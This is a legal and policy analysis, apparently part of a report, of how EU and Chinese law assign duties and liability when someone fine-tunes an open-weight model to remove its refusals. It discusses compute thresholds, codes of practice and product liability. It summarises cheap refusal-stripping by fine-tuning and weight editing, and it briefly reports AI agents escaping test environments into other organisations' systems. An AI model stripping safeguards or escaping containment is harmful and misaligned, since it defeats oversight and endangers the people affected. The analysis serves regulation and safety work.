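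Now suppose that someone fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens. This takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1/500,000 of the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so for ordinary fine-tuning the one-third rule depends only on the amount of text. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used.

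| Line | FLOP | Tokens needed to reach it with this model | Multiple of the 10-million-token job |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 draft | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 7.9 billion | 790 |
| Fallback, if the original's compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion | 7,900 |
| One third of the original's compute | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion | 500,000 |

The European Commission also lets companies estimate compute from the number of chips, how long they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. It assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half of that. On those figures, eight chips would finish the 10-million-token job in about 18 minutes but would need almost 17 years to reach the one-third threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are wrong by up to 30 per cent, but an error of that size would not bring the job close to the threshold.

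Deliberately removing refusals usually takes far less than 10 million tokens. Qi and colleagues used between ten and a hundred examples. If a hundred examples averaged 500 tokens each and the modifier trained on them five times, the total would be 250,000 tokens, one 20-millionth of the threshold. Editing the weights directly would count for almost nothing toward the threshold. Even the April 2025 draft would have missed these cases by a wide margin.

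The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. A company that trained the same model on 100 billion tokens of medical text would use 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, which exceeds the fallback threshold but is only 2 per cent of the threshold under the main rule. The company could become a provider merely because the original developer had kept its training figures secret. This should be uncommon, since a modifier must first try to estimate the original model's training compute, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can at least count its parameters.

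### Could removing refusals count anyway?

The one-third figure is only an indicator, so a modification could be significant even if it used almost no computing. The rule covers a significant change in any one of generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk partly by negative effects on public health, safety and security, and a highly capable model that will help anyone make a biological weapon seems to pose more of that risk than one that refuses.

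Several lawyers leave room for the argument that a fine-tuner can become responsible for a model even if the change took little compute. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that compute is not the only criterion that could show a significant change. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the degree of change needed is assessed case by case. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says a company that does modest fine-tuning has no model-provider duties if it is well below the compute threshold and has not materially altered the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small job that materially alters systemic risk would not meet the second condition. Hacker and Holweg go furthest and argue that changing the weights responsible for refusals typically counts as a substantial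 modification, even when it takes little compute.

The European Commission gives modifiers a different impression in its answers to common questions, where it tells them that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* similarly says that the modifier's compute "must be greater than" a third. Freshfields writes more cautiously that a significant change "is assumed" above that threshold, which leaves open what happens below it.

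The guidelines also favour the modifier by leaving out an exception. The Commission wrote that a model below the compute threshold may exceptionally count as general-purpose if it can in fact perform a wide range of tasks, but it included no similar exception for modifiers below the one-third threshold.

Either side could cite another passage, in which the Commission does not let a developer escape the systemic-risk category by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, because it considers that the model still poses the risks. A modifier could argue that if adding safeguards does not remove systemic risk, removing them does not add any. This argument seems weak, because the category depends on what a model can do, while the test for modifiers concerns a change in risk. A duty to reduce risk also makes sense only if safeguards can reduce it.

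Modifiers have a better argument based on foreseeability. The Commission shifts duties to them partly on the grounds that the original developer cannot foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. But since 2023, any developer that publishes a model's weights has been able to foresee that somebody will remove the model's refusals. On that reasoning, the original developer should cover this danger in its risk assessment, which it has to keep up to date after release.

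The systemic-risk argument cannot be used for many models. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the example falls below the level at which the Act presumes those capabilities. A regulator would have to show that the loss of refusals had changed the model's generality or capabilities. That would be hard, because a stripped model can do much the same things as before, as Dombrowski and colleagues found, but refuses less often.

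The argument that removing refusals is a significant change is therefore reasonable for a systemic-risk model and weak for any other. Even for a systemic-risk model, the Commission would find it awkward to fine someone who stayed below the one-third compute threshold, because it has publicly described that threshold as the test. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who are compliance professionals, treat the matter as unsettled in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. They offer companies a choice between documenting every modification as a precaution and documenting only those that cross the compute threshold or clearly change the model's behaviour or risk.

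The programmer might also become a provider by putting a new name on the model. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that puts its own brand on someone else's general-purpose model should become its provider even without changing it, by analogy with the rule for high-risk systems. They think a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid this. A pseudonym on Hugging Face is probably closer to a made-up name than to a brand. Orrick also thinks that release under the modifier's own name or trademark could shift responsibility. Endal and colleagues, however, describe an IT firm that sold chatbots built on GPT-4 under a new name and decided that it was not a model provider because it had changed so little.

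The guidelines also don't address a series of small modifications. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case their changes add up to the one-third threshold. This would not help on Hugging Face, where a dozen people might each do a little fine-tuning on one another's models without any of them coming near the threshold.

### Compute as a stand-in for risk

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose compute because thousands of companies and individuals may need to check whether the rules apply to them, and compute combines model size and the amount of data in a single number that is fairly easy to estimate.

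CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as developers get better at fine-tuning, building small specialised models and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). Endal and colleagues add that modifiers may struggle to measure compute, and that some changes that greatly affect risk need very little of it.

The rule can also miss changes that make a model more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study by Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most of the techniques improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. If cost is a fair guide to compute, a modifier could make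 a model much more capable with about a thirtieth of the compute needed to trigger the rule.

The main argument against a lower threshold is that it would burden many people who do no harm. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows fine-tuning, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. Most of these customers presumably wanted a better sales assistant or a tool for searching documents. Regulation also tends to burden small firms more, and upstream companies probably lack the time or specialist knowledge to adapt their models to every hospital and bank themselves.

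Lowering the compute threshold would also cover harmless fine-tuners before it covered people who remove safeguards. On the same model, training on one of Fraser and colleagues' harmless datasets would take roughly a thousand times more computing than training on the ten examples with which Qi and colleagues removed refusals. A threshold between the two would cover only the harmless training, and one low enough to cover the ten examples would cover nearly all fine-tuning. This is a good reason not to lower the threshold, but it also means that no compute threshold can identify the people who remove safeguards.

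### Adding a check on consequences

Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, who studies operations management, would keep the one-third threshold and add a second trigger. They first considered treating all fine-tuning as substantial until tests showed that the model's risks had not materially changed. This would fit the AI Act, which generally matches duties to risk, but they thought it too burdensome for companies without the staff to run such tests.

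They propose a "compute and consequence scanning" test instead. The modifier checks how much computing the change took, then works through what could go wrong and who would suffer. The method comes from engineering, where companies rank possible failures by severity, likely frequency and ease of detection. If the scan reveals a major new risk, the modifier becomes a provider however little computing the change took. The modifier would take on the safety duties for systemic-risk models if the change increased systemic risk, and only the ordinary provider duties if it increased other risks.

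In their examples, a company that connects a model to an ordinary corporate archive would not become a provider, but one that connects it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally be harmless, unlike fine-tuning on hate speech. A firm would typically become a provider if it trained a chatbot on human feedback but left out psychological warning signs, so that the chatbot sometimes gave suicidal users harmful advice.

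The scan works best when the danger is visible in the data or the purpose. The maker of the chatbot for high-school students would see nothing alarming in either, but could still weaken the model's refusals. Hacker and Holweg's confidence in curated industrial data is a little surprising, since they know that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They also recommend running the same tests on the original and altered models and comparing the results, which would be more likely than the scan to reveal the problem. Finally, they suggest a voluntary repository of unaltered models, so that a regulator or court could check whether a fault was there from the start.

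Another difficulty is that the modifier carries out the scan, and someone who strips refusals on purpose is unlikely to assess the consequences honestly. The test would still be of some use, because the Commission could treat that person as a provider without measuring how much computing the modification used.

Under existing law, the proposal depends on an analogy with Article 25, which covers only high-risk systems. Hacker and Holweg would prefer the Commission to settle the matter through a delegated act, a form of binding secondary legislation. They also want duties between the present extremes. A modifier who makes a substantial change would have to do a proportionate risk evaluation before release, while one who makes a minor change would only have to do an internal analysis and keep records.

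### Regulating modifiers, original developers or neither

Williams and colleagues ask more broadly whether the law should regulate modifiers directly at all. If it did, they would limit the duties to modifiers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. Such a modifier might have to test the altered model for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents. But a person who fine-tunes through a hosted service may lack the access and information to find a problem, let alone fix it, though someone who has downloaded the weights is better placed.

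Lawmakers could also require original developers to guard against later modification, for example by limiting which changes customers can make. These developers are far fewer in number than fine-tuners and have more money and expertise. But they cannot predict every modification, and a nervous developer might forbid useful ones. If a developer's precautions failed, a regulator might have no power to act against the person who defeated them.

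A government could instead leave regulation as it is, issue voluntary guidance and clarify how ordinary compensation law applies to modifiers. That would keep the rules narrow but might not reduce the risk by much. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

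They conclude that governments should publish guidance, include some protection against modification in any rules for original developers, and watch the field in case targeted duties for modifiers become necessary. They wrote this in March 2025, before the European Commission had published even its draft, and the EU has ended up fairly close to it. The one-third rule formally regulates modifiers, but the Commission expects few of them to meet it at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

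### Triggers based on capabilities or safeguards

A law could judge an altered model by its capabilities instead of by compute. The AI Act already does this in part, since the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute, and can add benchmarks to the criteria. A capability test would suit cases where a modifier trains a model to be much better at finding software vulnerabilities, but not cases where a modifier removes refusals, because that leaves capabilities roughly unchanged. If the altered model failed such a test, the original would usually fail too if tested with its safeguards off.

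A rule that makes a modifier responsible for weakening safeguards would fit better, and it could depend on a measured effect. In Qi and colleagues' results, a threshold of a 40-percentage-point rise in the harmfulness rate would have neatly separated the harmful training examples from the harmless data. That threshold might not work on other models or tests, and variation between random seeds could cause a well-meaning firm to exceed it.

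Measuring an effect also requires a baseline. Under Article 25, the baseline for high-risk systems is the assessment that the provider carried out before putting the system on the market, including the changes it planned for. Schnurr notes that systems built on general-purpose models generally lack such an assessment. A safeguard rule would need a baseline too, perhaps a standard set of dangerous requests with the original model's results on record. The set would have to leave out requests like those DeepSeek-R1 refused until Perplexity removed the refusals, unless the legislature wanted to protect those refusals as well.

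The alternative is to look at the modifier's purpose. This would spare the maker of the school chatbot, who weakened the refusals by accident, but it would leave nobody with a duty to notice the change. Purpose may not be hard to prove when people advertise their models as "uncensored". Williams and colleagues mention a 2025 British bill that takes this approach to one kind of harm, with a criminal offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

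The EU's recently adopted Digital Omnibus prohibits AI systems for creating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply. According to Mayer Brown, the ban covers both systems meant for this purpose and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban applies regardless of how much computing a company uses, so a firm that built an image app on a stripped model could break it after an afternoon's work. But the ban applies only to AI systems, and under Recital 97 a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A programmer who uploaded only the altered weights might therefore not be covered.

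## What the EU still asks of the original developer, and who pays for harm

A fine-tuner who removes a model's refusals rarely uses close to a third of the compute used to train the model, so the European Commission will normally still treat the original developer as the model's only provider. That developer's duties depend mainly on whether the model has systemic risk. A company that sells a chatbot built on the altered copy also has duties, and anyone harmed has to seek compensation under a different body of law.

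### Documentation, and who can skip it

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents. One describes how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and the AI Office or a national authority can demand to see it. The other goes to companies that plan to build the model into an AI system, and it must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model (European Commission, *Article 53*).

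This second set could help the maker of the school chatbot, who accidentally weakened a model's refusals. A developer that knows ordinary fine-tuning weakens its model's refusals could reasonably describe this as a limitation. But the European Commission's summary of the required contents, which ranges from acceptable-use policies to training data, does not mention how well refusals hold up after further training.

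Developers of open-weight models can often skip both sets, unless their model has systemic risk. They qualify if their licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, they publish the weights with information on architecture and usage, and they do not make money from the release. As a result, a small firm that downloads a model and fine-tunes it alone is the least likely to be warned that the model's refusals are fragile, even though it needs that warning most.

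The licence condition may also discourage developers from taking the sensible precaution of forbidding users to remove a model's refusals. A licence with that ban no longer plainly allows modification, so the developer could lose the exemption.

### Safeguards that have to withstand fine-tuning

Article 55 places additional duties on providers of models with systemic risk, including open-weight models. They must evaluate the model, including through deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks they find. The wording in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) covers risks from a model's development, release or use, and does not limit "use" to use by the developer.

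Article 55 leaves the details to a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what companies promise to do when they sign its safety and security chapter. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate another adequate way to comply.

Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which the code says includes fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model complies despite its refusal training). The robustness required depends partly on how the company releases the model. The rest of the chapter suggests that publishing the weights doesn't lower the standard, though a developer could argue that nobody can expect much of a safeguard that strangers are free to edit. The chapter treats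 the release strategy, and a model's vulnerability to people removing its guardrails, as possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories may release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting round the safeguards. A developer should therefore not publish the weights of a model that is safe enough only while it refuses, if anyone can remove the refusals for a few dollars.

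The code also requires the kind of testing with safeguards off that Dombrowski and colleagues found missing in 2025. Signatories have to test with the same level of skill as the people likely to misuse the model, and the code suggests fine-tuning as one method. They also have to give their testers the version with the fewest safeguards. They then report to the AI Office how the risks with safeguards in place compare with those of the model at its most capable. This comparison is close to the safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured. The public may see only a summary of the results.

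A weakness in these promises is that Samwald and colleagues let each company decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as it justifies the choice. Two developers could get the same test results for a stripped model, and one might publish the weights while the other held them back. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification, but the code gives it no fixed standard to enforce.

The chapter also applies to few models. The experts who led the drafting had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Many well-known open-weight models probably fall outside. Google trained the largest version of Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, on 14 trillion tokens. By the Commission's rule of thumb, that took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold at which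 the Act presumes systemic risk. Llama 3.3, the other model in the Financial Times test, has 70 billion weights and is also below the threshold. Unless the Commission designates such models individually, their developers have no duty under Article 55 to make the refusals robust.

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu were not on the list, so several of the most important publishers of open weights had not made the promise about fine-tuning. Article 55 still binds them if they put a systemic-risk model on the EU market, but the Commission would have to argue from the Act's general wording.

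### Copies the developer no longer controls

Suppose the base model in the poisoning case does have systemic risk and its developer signed the code. The developer's cybersecurity promise ends as soon as it publishes the weights, since there is nothing left to steal. The code also exempts from this promise any model less capable than one people can already download.

Monitoring continues until the developer retires the model. The developer has no logs from other people's computers, so it has to rely on outside evidence. The code's suggestions include watching software repositories, public forums and social media, and collecting reports of licence breaches. An obvious start would be to search Hugging Face for "uncensored" versions of the developer's model.

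If the developer learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved in a serious incident, it has to report this to the AI Office. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The report should explain any failure or circumvention of safeguards, as far as the developer knows. If an incident seriously undermines the justification for release that the developer gave the AI Office, the developer must also update that justification.

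It is less clear whether a copy that a stranger has stripped still counts as "their model". In the code's glossary, a model can have many versions, including fine-tuned ones and ones with few or no safeguards, but the definition leaves open whether versions made by outsiders count. They probably should. If the programmer's changes are too small to make the programmer a provider, the altered copy has not become a new model with a new responsible party, and excluding it would leave nobody to report the death. The chapter's rule of interpretation, which favours the purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, supports this reading.

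Even on that reading, the developer's duty is to find out and report. The code mentions withdrawing or recalling a model whose risks have become unacceptable, and the Commission can demand this under the Act, but neither measure would delete the copy on the programmer's laptop. For open-weight models, the duty is therefore most effective before release.

### What a company running a stripped chatbot owes

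Under the AI Act, the app firm in the poisoning case is the provider of an AI system, because it built one and sells it under its own name, though it is also a deployer in the everyday sense. CMS reaches the same conclusion about a company that builds a customer-facing chatbot on someone else's model. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The subscriber who looked up poisons at home is therefore not a deployer and has no obligations under the Act.

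If the chatbot is for ordinary conversation, the firm has to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, mark AI-generated output so software can recognise it, and support its staff in learning about AI. These duties do not require it to test whether the model refuses dangerous requests or to add a filter. Releasing the app under an open-source licence would leave the transparency duties in place but exempt the firm from most of the others.

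The firm might break an older ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The system must also distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, whether as its aim or its effect. The subscriber in distress might qualify if they have a mental illness that amounts to a disability. But a regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited the illness, and just answering a question about self-harm may not be enough.

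The Act comes closest to an explicit duty to keep refusals working in its new ban on systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus, on EUR-Lex, lists refusal training as a possible safeguard. A provider that does not intend such output still breaks the ban if it lacks reasonable safeguards and the output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification".

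The law does not define a significant technical modification. Retraining a model is arguably always significant, in which case the original provider need not guard against it. But a modifier can remove refusals in minutes for very little money, so the effort is trivial even if the effect is large. A regulator would probably find it easier to act against a firm that built an app on an already stripped model, since the app's users don't have to modify anything.

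AlgorithmWatch (2026), an advocacy group, argued before the law's adoption that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text partly adopts this position. Providers must correct misuse they observe or others report, but only through measures that are reasonable for the system, and the recital lists open-source release as a consideration. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

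### How Article 25 moves responsibility

The firm would have far more to do if it sold the chatbot for a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The company must then manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements.

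Schnurr gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to filter CVs and produce a shortlist. The company becomes the provider because it changed the chatbot's purpose, even if it made no technical change. Removing refusals would not affect that result. Schnurr finds it unclear whether responsibility also moves to a company that lets all its staff use a general assistant, if some people in the personnel department use it to summarise or compare CVs.

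Removing refusals from a system that has already been assessed could count as a substantial change. A change is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Unlike the one-third rule for models, this test has no minimum amount of computing. A hospital supplier that removed the refusals from an approved medical assistant could therefore become its provider, even if the fine-tuning took only an afternoon.

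Once responsibility moves to a new provider, the first provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new one. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The first provider does not have this duty if it has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

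Suppliers of models and components must also agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and help they will give. Article 25 generally exempts free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. Formally, then, a company that builds a recruitment tool on the programmer's upload needs a written agreement with someone known only by a pseudonym, so a careful company would choose another model.

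All this lies some way off. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to late 2027 or 2028, as Schnurr reports.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In the year before it could fine providers, the Commission offered to help companies comply and treated signatories that had not yet kept every promise as acting in good faith. Models on the market before August 2, 2025, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, so the rules already apply to it.

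About three weeks after its powers began, the Commission sent formal requests for information to several developers, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in Jahangir's (2026) interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The news service MLex named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the recipients. The requests concerned the companies' safety practices and compliance in general. Meta's inclusion shows that a company can receive a request even if it publishes its models' weights or declines to sign the code.

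The Commission has since taken most interest in AI agents that got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December. Those incidents happened under the developers' control, which makes them easier to pursue than cases where a stranger altered a copy of the model. Investigating them will show how the Commission applies Article 55, but not whether "their model" includes a version stripped of its safeguards.

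### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The poisoned neighbour would probably use the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which replaces a law from 1985, to recover hospital bills, since fines do not cover them. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, so no court has yet applied it to a stripped model.

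EU countries have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. The neighbour's legal position could therefore depend for a time on which country the poisoning happened in. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software.

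The new directive ends that dispute. Software is a product whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and the recitals name AI systems as an example. They do not mention bare model weights. Weights are probably software too, or at least a component, because they determine what a program does when it runs. But the recitals exclude "mere source code" and the contents of digital files, and a defendant could argue that this exclusion covers weights.

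Individuals, but not companies, can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking account of foreseeable use.

The app firm is the most obvious defendant because it sells the software as a business and ran no filter. It could argue that it supplied only information, citing a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed dangerous health advice, to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The neighbour could answer that the software itself is defective because it produces dangerous instructions on request. The neighbour's argument seems better, though the distinction is narrow.

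The firm could also blame the subscriber who carried out the poisoning, but the directive does not let it reduce its liability just because a third party contributed to the harm. The neighbour still has to show that the defect caused the injury, and a court might decide that a deliberate crime was the real cause. The subscriber who injured himself would not face that problem, but a court could reduce his compensation if he was partly at fault.

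### Can the neighbour sue the programmer or the original developer?

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. If product-safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

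A court would not have to apply the one-third rule, because the Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act. Under the directive's own test, stripping refusals would clearly increase the risk. But a developer that followed the code of practice will have assessed fine-tuning attacks before release, so the programmer could claim that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. That would penalize the developer for its care. A court could avoid this result by reading "foreseen" to cover only changes that the manufacturer planned for, not those it tried to prevent.

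The programmer is probably not liable anyway. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and uploading software to a public repository does not by itself make the activity commercial. Charging for the software does, and so does taking personal data in return, with narrow exceptions. A business that builds excluded software into a product is liable for the software's defects, so the app firm is liable here for what the programmer did.

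The original developer may not be able to rely on the exclusion. A large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services is arguably acting commercially, although the directive does not settle the point. The company would also have the defence that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model, because the refusals worked then. The neighbour could reply that a model was defective from the start if a stranger can remove its refusals in minutes.

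A manufacturer also cannot use that defence if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control, which includes changes by others that it authorised or consented to. An open licence that allows anyone to modify the model looks like consent. The developer would answer that permission to modify a model does not extend to making it dangerous, especially if its terms forbid harmful uses. A court would probably be reluctant to hold a developer liable for every stranger's changes, but the wording gives the neighbour a real argument. The argument is stronger when the customer used the developer's fine-tuning service, because the developer then made the change itself.

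Developers are unlikely to succeed with the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, because researchers have published cheap ways to remove a model's refusals since 2023.

### Easier proof

The neighbour has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the firm to hand over relevant evidence, such as its test results or records of what the chatbot told the subscriber. The court presumes that the product was defective if the firm refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Few such rules apply to an ordinary chatbot, so gaps in the AI Act also make compensation harder to obtain.

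When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can then try to disprove it. Open weights may make proof easier, because the neighbour's expert could download both the original model and the programmer's version and put the subscriber's question to each many times. Comparing the answers would show fairly directly what the modification changed.

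If several companies are liable, the neighbour can recover the full amount from any of them. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the neighbour can claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. But the AI Act exempts many foreign developers of open-weight models from appointing one, so in some cases the neighbour may have nobody in the EU to claim against.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

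A company whose servers were attacked with a stripped model cannot claim under product liability law, and nobody can use that law against a hobbyist who stripped a model for fun. In these cases, a claimant has to use each country's ordinary negligence law and prove that somebody was at fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did.

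In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states, and it formally withdrew it later that year. For a stripped chatbot, the withdrawal probably matters less than it seems, because the disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems and a presumption about causation would not have helped the neighbour find a pseudonymous programmer. The proposal would have been more useful to a company suing a known firm that had carelessly released an altered model.

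The escaped agents have revived the subject. Uuk told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, had pointed to gaps in protection for people and European businesses harmed by AI companies' experiments. Voss had led Parliament's work on the withdrawn proposal. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintained at a summit in Dublin in October 2026 that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. She may be right about prevention, but the Act contains no right to compensation.

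## China: the company that serves the public answers

In China, the main duties fall on whoever offers a generative AI service to the public, whether that company trained the model, fine-tuned it or pays another firm to run it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued these rules in the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which took effect on August 15 of that year. In the EU, by contrast, a fine-tuner's duties depend largely on how much computing the fine-tuning took.

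### When the duties apply

Article 2 of the Measures covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without serving the domestic public. A laboratory can therefore strip a model's refusals to study the result, and a bank can run a stripped model for its own staff, without any duty under the Measures.

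Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that offers such a service, expressly including through a programmable interface (an API). A company with no app of its own can therefore be a provider if other companies' apps send requests to its model. If one firm runs the model and another runs the app, both seem to qualify. It is less clear whether a firm that sells API access only to businesses is serving "the public".

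Suppose the app firm in the poisoning case sells its subscriptions in Shanghai. Under Article 9, it has the responsibilities of a producer of online content, as if it had written the instructions itself. It cannot defend itself to the regulator by saying that it only passed on what a model wrote, or that the programmer removed the refusals. Article 4 prohibits a service from producing content that promotes terrorism, violence or obscenity, among other things, and separately forbids endangering other people's physical or mental health.

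Under Article 14, when the firm discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities. If it discovers that a subscriber is using the chatbot illegally, it must warn, restrict or cut off that person, keep records and report that too. The firm can retrain the model in this case because it holds the programmer's weights. A firm that rents access to someone else's model would have to ask its supplier to do so or switch to another model.

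Regulators penalise breaches of the Measures under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, because the Measures set no fines of their own. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly and order corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. For a service run from abroad, the regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures", which probably means blocking it.

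### How filing reaches the original developer

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. *AI in Chains*, a 2023 critique of the rules, predicted that officials would read this condition so broadly that it would cover almost any chatbot open to the public.

Filing also gives the government some influence over the original developer. In February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document on how to carry out the assessment. It requires a provider that builds on a third party's foundation model to use one that the authorities have on file. An original developer that wants Chinese companies to build public services on its model therefore has a reason to get it through the tests.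 The duty is still the provider's, and a foreign developer breaks no rule by ignoring the filing system, although it may lose Chinese customers.

Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a commentary from the time, notes that the document has no legal force but expected companies to follow it, because regulators favour such documents and had no other detailed guide to the assessment. It called the ban on unregistered American open models "a big deal" that would hurt the many Chinese start-ups then using Llama 2 if the authorities enforced it.

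The ban on unfiled foundation models may have lapsed. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard based on the 2024 document. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and has no clause requiring a filed foundation model. It only recommends that a service disclose which foundation model it uses, and assessors treat that disclosure as optional. Regulators could still insist on filed models in practice, perhaps under Article 7 of the Measures, which requires base models from lawful sources. A cautious company would probably keep using a filed model.

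Neither document settles whether a stripped copy of a filed model still counts as filed. It would be odd if the copy did, since the developer would have passed the tests with refusals that the copy no longer has.

Chinese regulators also have a lighter procedure, called registration, for services that directly use a model someone else has already filed, for example through an API. The company registers with the regulator's local office instead of making a full filing. A company that fine-tunes the model first would probably have to make a full filing, because it is no longer offering quite what the original developer filed.

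### What a fine-tuner has to test again

A modifier that offers its altered model to the public becomes a provider, no matter how little computing power it used. The 2025 standard counts fine-tuning data as training data, so the modifier has to check that data as well as the finished model.

| What the provider checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
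| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

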